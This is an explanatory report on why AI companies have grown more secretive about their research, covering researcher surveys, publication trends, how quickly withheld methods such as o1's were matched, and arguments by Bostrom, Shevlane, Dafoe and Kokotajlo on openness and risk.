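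These answers can be consistent, since most respondents apparently wanted somebody to think about the risks and still expected the method to be published. It is also much easier to agree in a survey that institutions should review research than to let a committee delay your own paper. The survey took place in the year of GPT-2, just after OpenAI had made the subject famous, so we cannot infer from it how much support review would have had ten years earlier.

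*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. The researchers invited nearly 100,000 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. The researchers deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have meant free access to a trained model and others everything needed to make one.

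The most common answer to what worried respondents most about AI was malicious use, named by 11% of those who answered. About 3% named existential risk. People who support openness may therefore still see danger in AI. Only about 4% of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is also a poor guide to opinion inside the companies with the most to keep secret.

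### How the large companies closed

According to MIT Sloan, the number of published AI papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, employees at the leading companies were under pressure to keep their advances quiet, and some had to stop publishing papers.

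OpenAI's change of course is the best documented case. When it started as a charity in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Less than a month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and co-author of AlexNet, privately emailed Elon Musk and other founders about an essay on the dangers of making AI open. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He therefore thought that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

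This email is unusually good evidence of a safety motive, because Sutskever wrote it in private before OpenAI had anything to sell. He also gave a self-interested reason for openness, saying that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so other correspondence might give a different impression. Still, the email shows that a leading researcher planned for secrecy while his organisation was advertising openness, and someone could have done the same before 2012.

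OpenAI announced in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It released its first large language model, GPT-1, openly, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It released GPT-2 in stages, then sold access to GPT-3 but published a detailed paper on it. In March 2023 it published a long technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI gave both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models as reasons for leaving these out.

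Sutskever defended the change in an interview that month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes his prediction that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025, when it again released a language model with open weights, which anyone could download and run. It still did not publish full details of how it made the model.

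Google had published more of the important methods than any other organization, including the Transformer. In early 2023 its head of AI research reportedly told staff that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, that the laboratory had made it harder for researchers to get papers approved and required them to wait six months before publishing "strategic" work on generative AI. One of the researchers said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

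Other measures also suggest that AI companies are becoming less open. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models and how people use them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition, announced in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing and the effects of their products. The compilers changed some of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) relays another Stanford report's finding that the most advanced models were the least transparent.

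Even developers who let people download their models have become less open about their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed training data made up more than 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. These shares give more weight to popular models, so they are a better measure of what people use than of what the typical developer does.

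### Counting company papers

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for exposing unreliable medical research, and his team posted a study of what AI start-ups publish. It covered all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them, or 52%, had never led a paper. The headline goes too far, because some of the 166 may have contributed to papers that others led. In 2025 the 317 companies together led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about one in a thousand.

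Sixteen companies produced 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone received 39% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. The correlation between a company's value and its number of papers was practically zero (0.017), so investors do not seem to reward publishing.

The study is less alarming than it sounds because it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose shares trade publicly, and many of the 317 companies sell applications and may do little research. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, adds that the team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many companies now announce their work. The study counted 2,077 publications, a third of them preprints. It does provide good evidence that an AI company can now be worth billions without contributing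 much to the scientific literature.

### Safety or money?

The large companies have cited both competition and safety as reasons for publishing less. In the same 2023 interview about GPT-4, Sutskever said that competition was at that point the more important reason, though he expected this to change. His statement is credible because safety would have been the more flattering answer.

The timing also favours the commercial explanation. OpenAI's researchers had worried about dangerous AI since 2015, but the company published detailed methods until 2020. Companies tightened their rules most after ChatGPT showed how much money language models could make. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas whom Xu quotes, contrasts the industry with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing a method.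 Google patented parts of the Transformer, but another researcher told Xu that nobody paid Google for it.

What a company withholds can also suggest its motives. We would expect a company that wanted only to prevent harm to withhold powerful methods but publish weaknesses, failed safeguards and unflattering comparisons. One former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked a paper that would have made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. DeepMind also withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, when it published the method in *Nature* in May 2024. It had consulted experts on biological risks, but its staff also said openly that they did not want to harm a sister company's drug-discovery business. More than a thousand scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code six months after publication.

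The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might cite responsibility to justify an overly restrictive policy when it really wanted to protect its intellectual property. Sutskever's email is evidence that safety concerns played some part in OpenAI's secrecy, but commercial advantage probably explains most of the secrecy about methods since 2022.

### How long the secrets last

A company can hide a method without slowing its rivals much if they soon find it themselves. For some restricted systems, the table gives the time between the announcement and the appearance of a rough equivalent outside the company.

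| System | Announced | What the developer withheld | Outside equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | Trained model | Meta's OPT, May 2022 | 24 months |
| Llama, Meta | February 2023 | Weights, except from approved applicants | Leaked copy, March 2023 | 1 week |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | Trained model and nearly all technical details | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
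| AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Code and trained model | Chai Discovery's Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1, OpenAI | September 2024 | Trained model and most details of the method | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

"Equivalent" is used loosely here, because the comparisons rely partly on the newer developers' own tests. The list also leaves out any method that nobody has matched. Llama is the only leak on the list. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that Meta first tried to remove the leaked copies, then released the next version openly in July 2023.

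OpenAI's o1 is the most informative case on methods. It was the first widely available "reasoning model", a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. It also hid the model's full working from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

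On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model with similar scores, and released its weights. Its method is fairly simple. The model produces a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. In a simplified version a correct answer earns a reward *r* of one and a wrong answer earns zero. The program then calculates how much better each answer was than the rest of its group:

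A = (r − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of sixteen answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in answers with a positive *A* more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the share of problems that DeepSeek's first version solved in a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, without anyone showing it worked examples of good reasoning.

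DeepSeek had published the formula in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published an account of training a reasoning model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This was a case of multiple discovery, although o1's success had shown that the approach was worth trying. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models, so DeepSeek may have had help that a researcher starting from scratch would not have had.

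Four months is also too short an estimate of how long OpenAI held the secret. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q\*, which later accounts connect with o1. If OpenAI had the main idea by then, its lead was at least fourteen months, still far short of the decades the suppression claim requires. But thousands of well-paid people were trying to match OpenAI in 2024, and far fewer people were working on neural networks in the 1990s.

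Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate compares scores on tests of ability and does not measure who knows which methods. Developers of open models might catch up by copying a rival model's outputs or by using more computation. The developer of a closed model might also keep a valuable method secret for years while everyone else reaches the same score without it.

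This comparison also understates the gap, because it counts from when companies announce their models, and they use them privately before then. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in his essay for the AI Futures Project that this delay was typically three to nine months. Adding it to Epoch's four months would put open models roughly seven to thirteen months behind what companies have internally. Kokotajlo was guessing from experience, but GPT-4 fits his range, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

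### Would more secrecy reduce harm?

In 2017 Nick Bostrom published a paper on openness in AI that separated its effects over time. He thought openness was probably good in the near term, because more people could use and improve the technology. His main worry was about a later race to build AI more capable than people. Suppose a careful developer is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival, and making its system safe would take *s* months. It can do the safety work and still finish first only if:

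s < L

Sharing methods shrinks a developer's lead, *L*. A developer with a four-month lead could not spend six months on safety work and stay ahead unless its rivals also slowed down. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy was always better, because openness might keep one group from gaining too much power. He thought sharing safety techniques was good in nearly every case.

In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question: whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they have the skill to use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders only if a defence exists and people can spread it widely. Publishing a computer security flaw often favours defenders, because a company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe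 warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field, since a software update cannot fix weaknesses in human eyesight.

Their argument supports caution about some results, but it is weaker where rivals will soon find the same thing, as DeepSeek did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes a similar approach to trained models, describing broad agreement that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from existing tools. The report adds that a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A developer who is unsure about the risk therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still release the model later.

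Kokotajlo came to think that the greater danger was a small group developing AGI in secret. He expected that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether such a system was trustworthy, and that company leaders and a few officials would make the decisions. He thought more openness could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into finding faults in the system and in the developer's safety arguments. He also doubted that secrecy would keep out the adversaries it was meant for. Soviet spies learned about the work of the wartime atomic bomb project even though the project hid it from most of Congress.

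Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems could do and outside scientists could study them, but terrorists could not get the weights. This answers part of Bostrom's worry, since a developer can reveal a model's abilities and faults without explaining how to build it. The plan depends on his view that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. If a dramatic announcement would still persuade some government or company to spend much more, openness about abilities could be harmful even if the weights were kept secret. The rush to copy o1 suggests that announcements do affect what rivals work on.

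Independent safety researchers complain that as companies stop publishing, people outside may waste years on problems that someone inside has already solved, or study systems that no longer resemble the best ones. Some have proposed a shared private space where outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements could read the companies' unpublished work. But academics need to publish, and each new member could leak something. Open weights help somewhat. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights.

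Companies now also let some outsiders test their restricted models, but they want some control over what the testers publish. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about trade secrets. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays the same Reuters investigation, Anthropic keeps the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, though the company says evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information. It had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said their main conclusions were unaffected.

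This kind of secrecy is hard to defend on Bostrom's grounds, because reports on a model's faults are what he most wanted developers to share. The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who also works with a competitor could pass technical details to it. But information they consider commercially sensitive often overlaps with the evidence of danger. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access to the models, and protection from retaliation by the companies.
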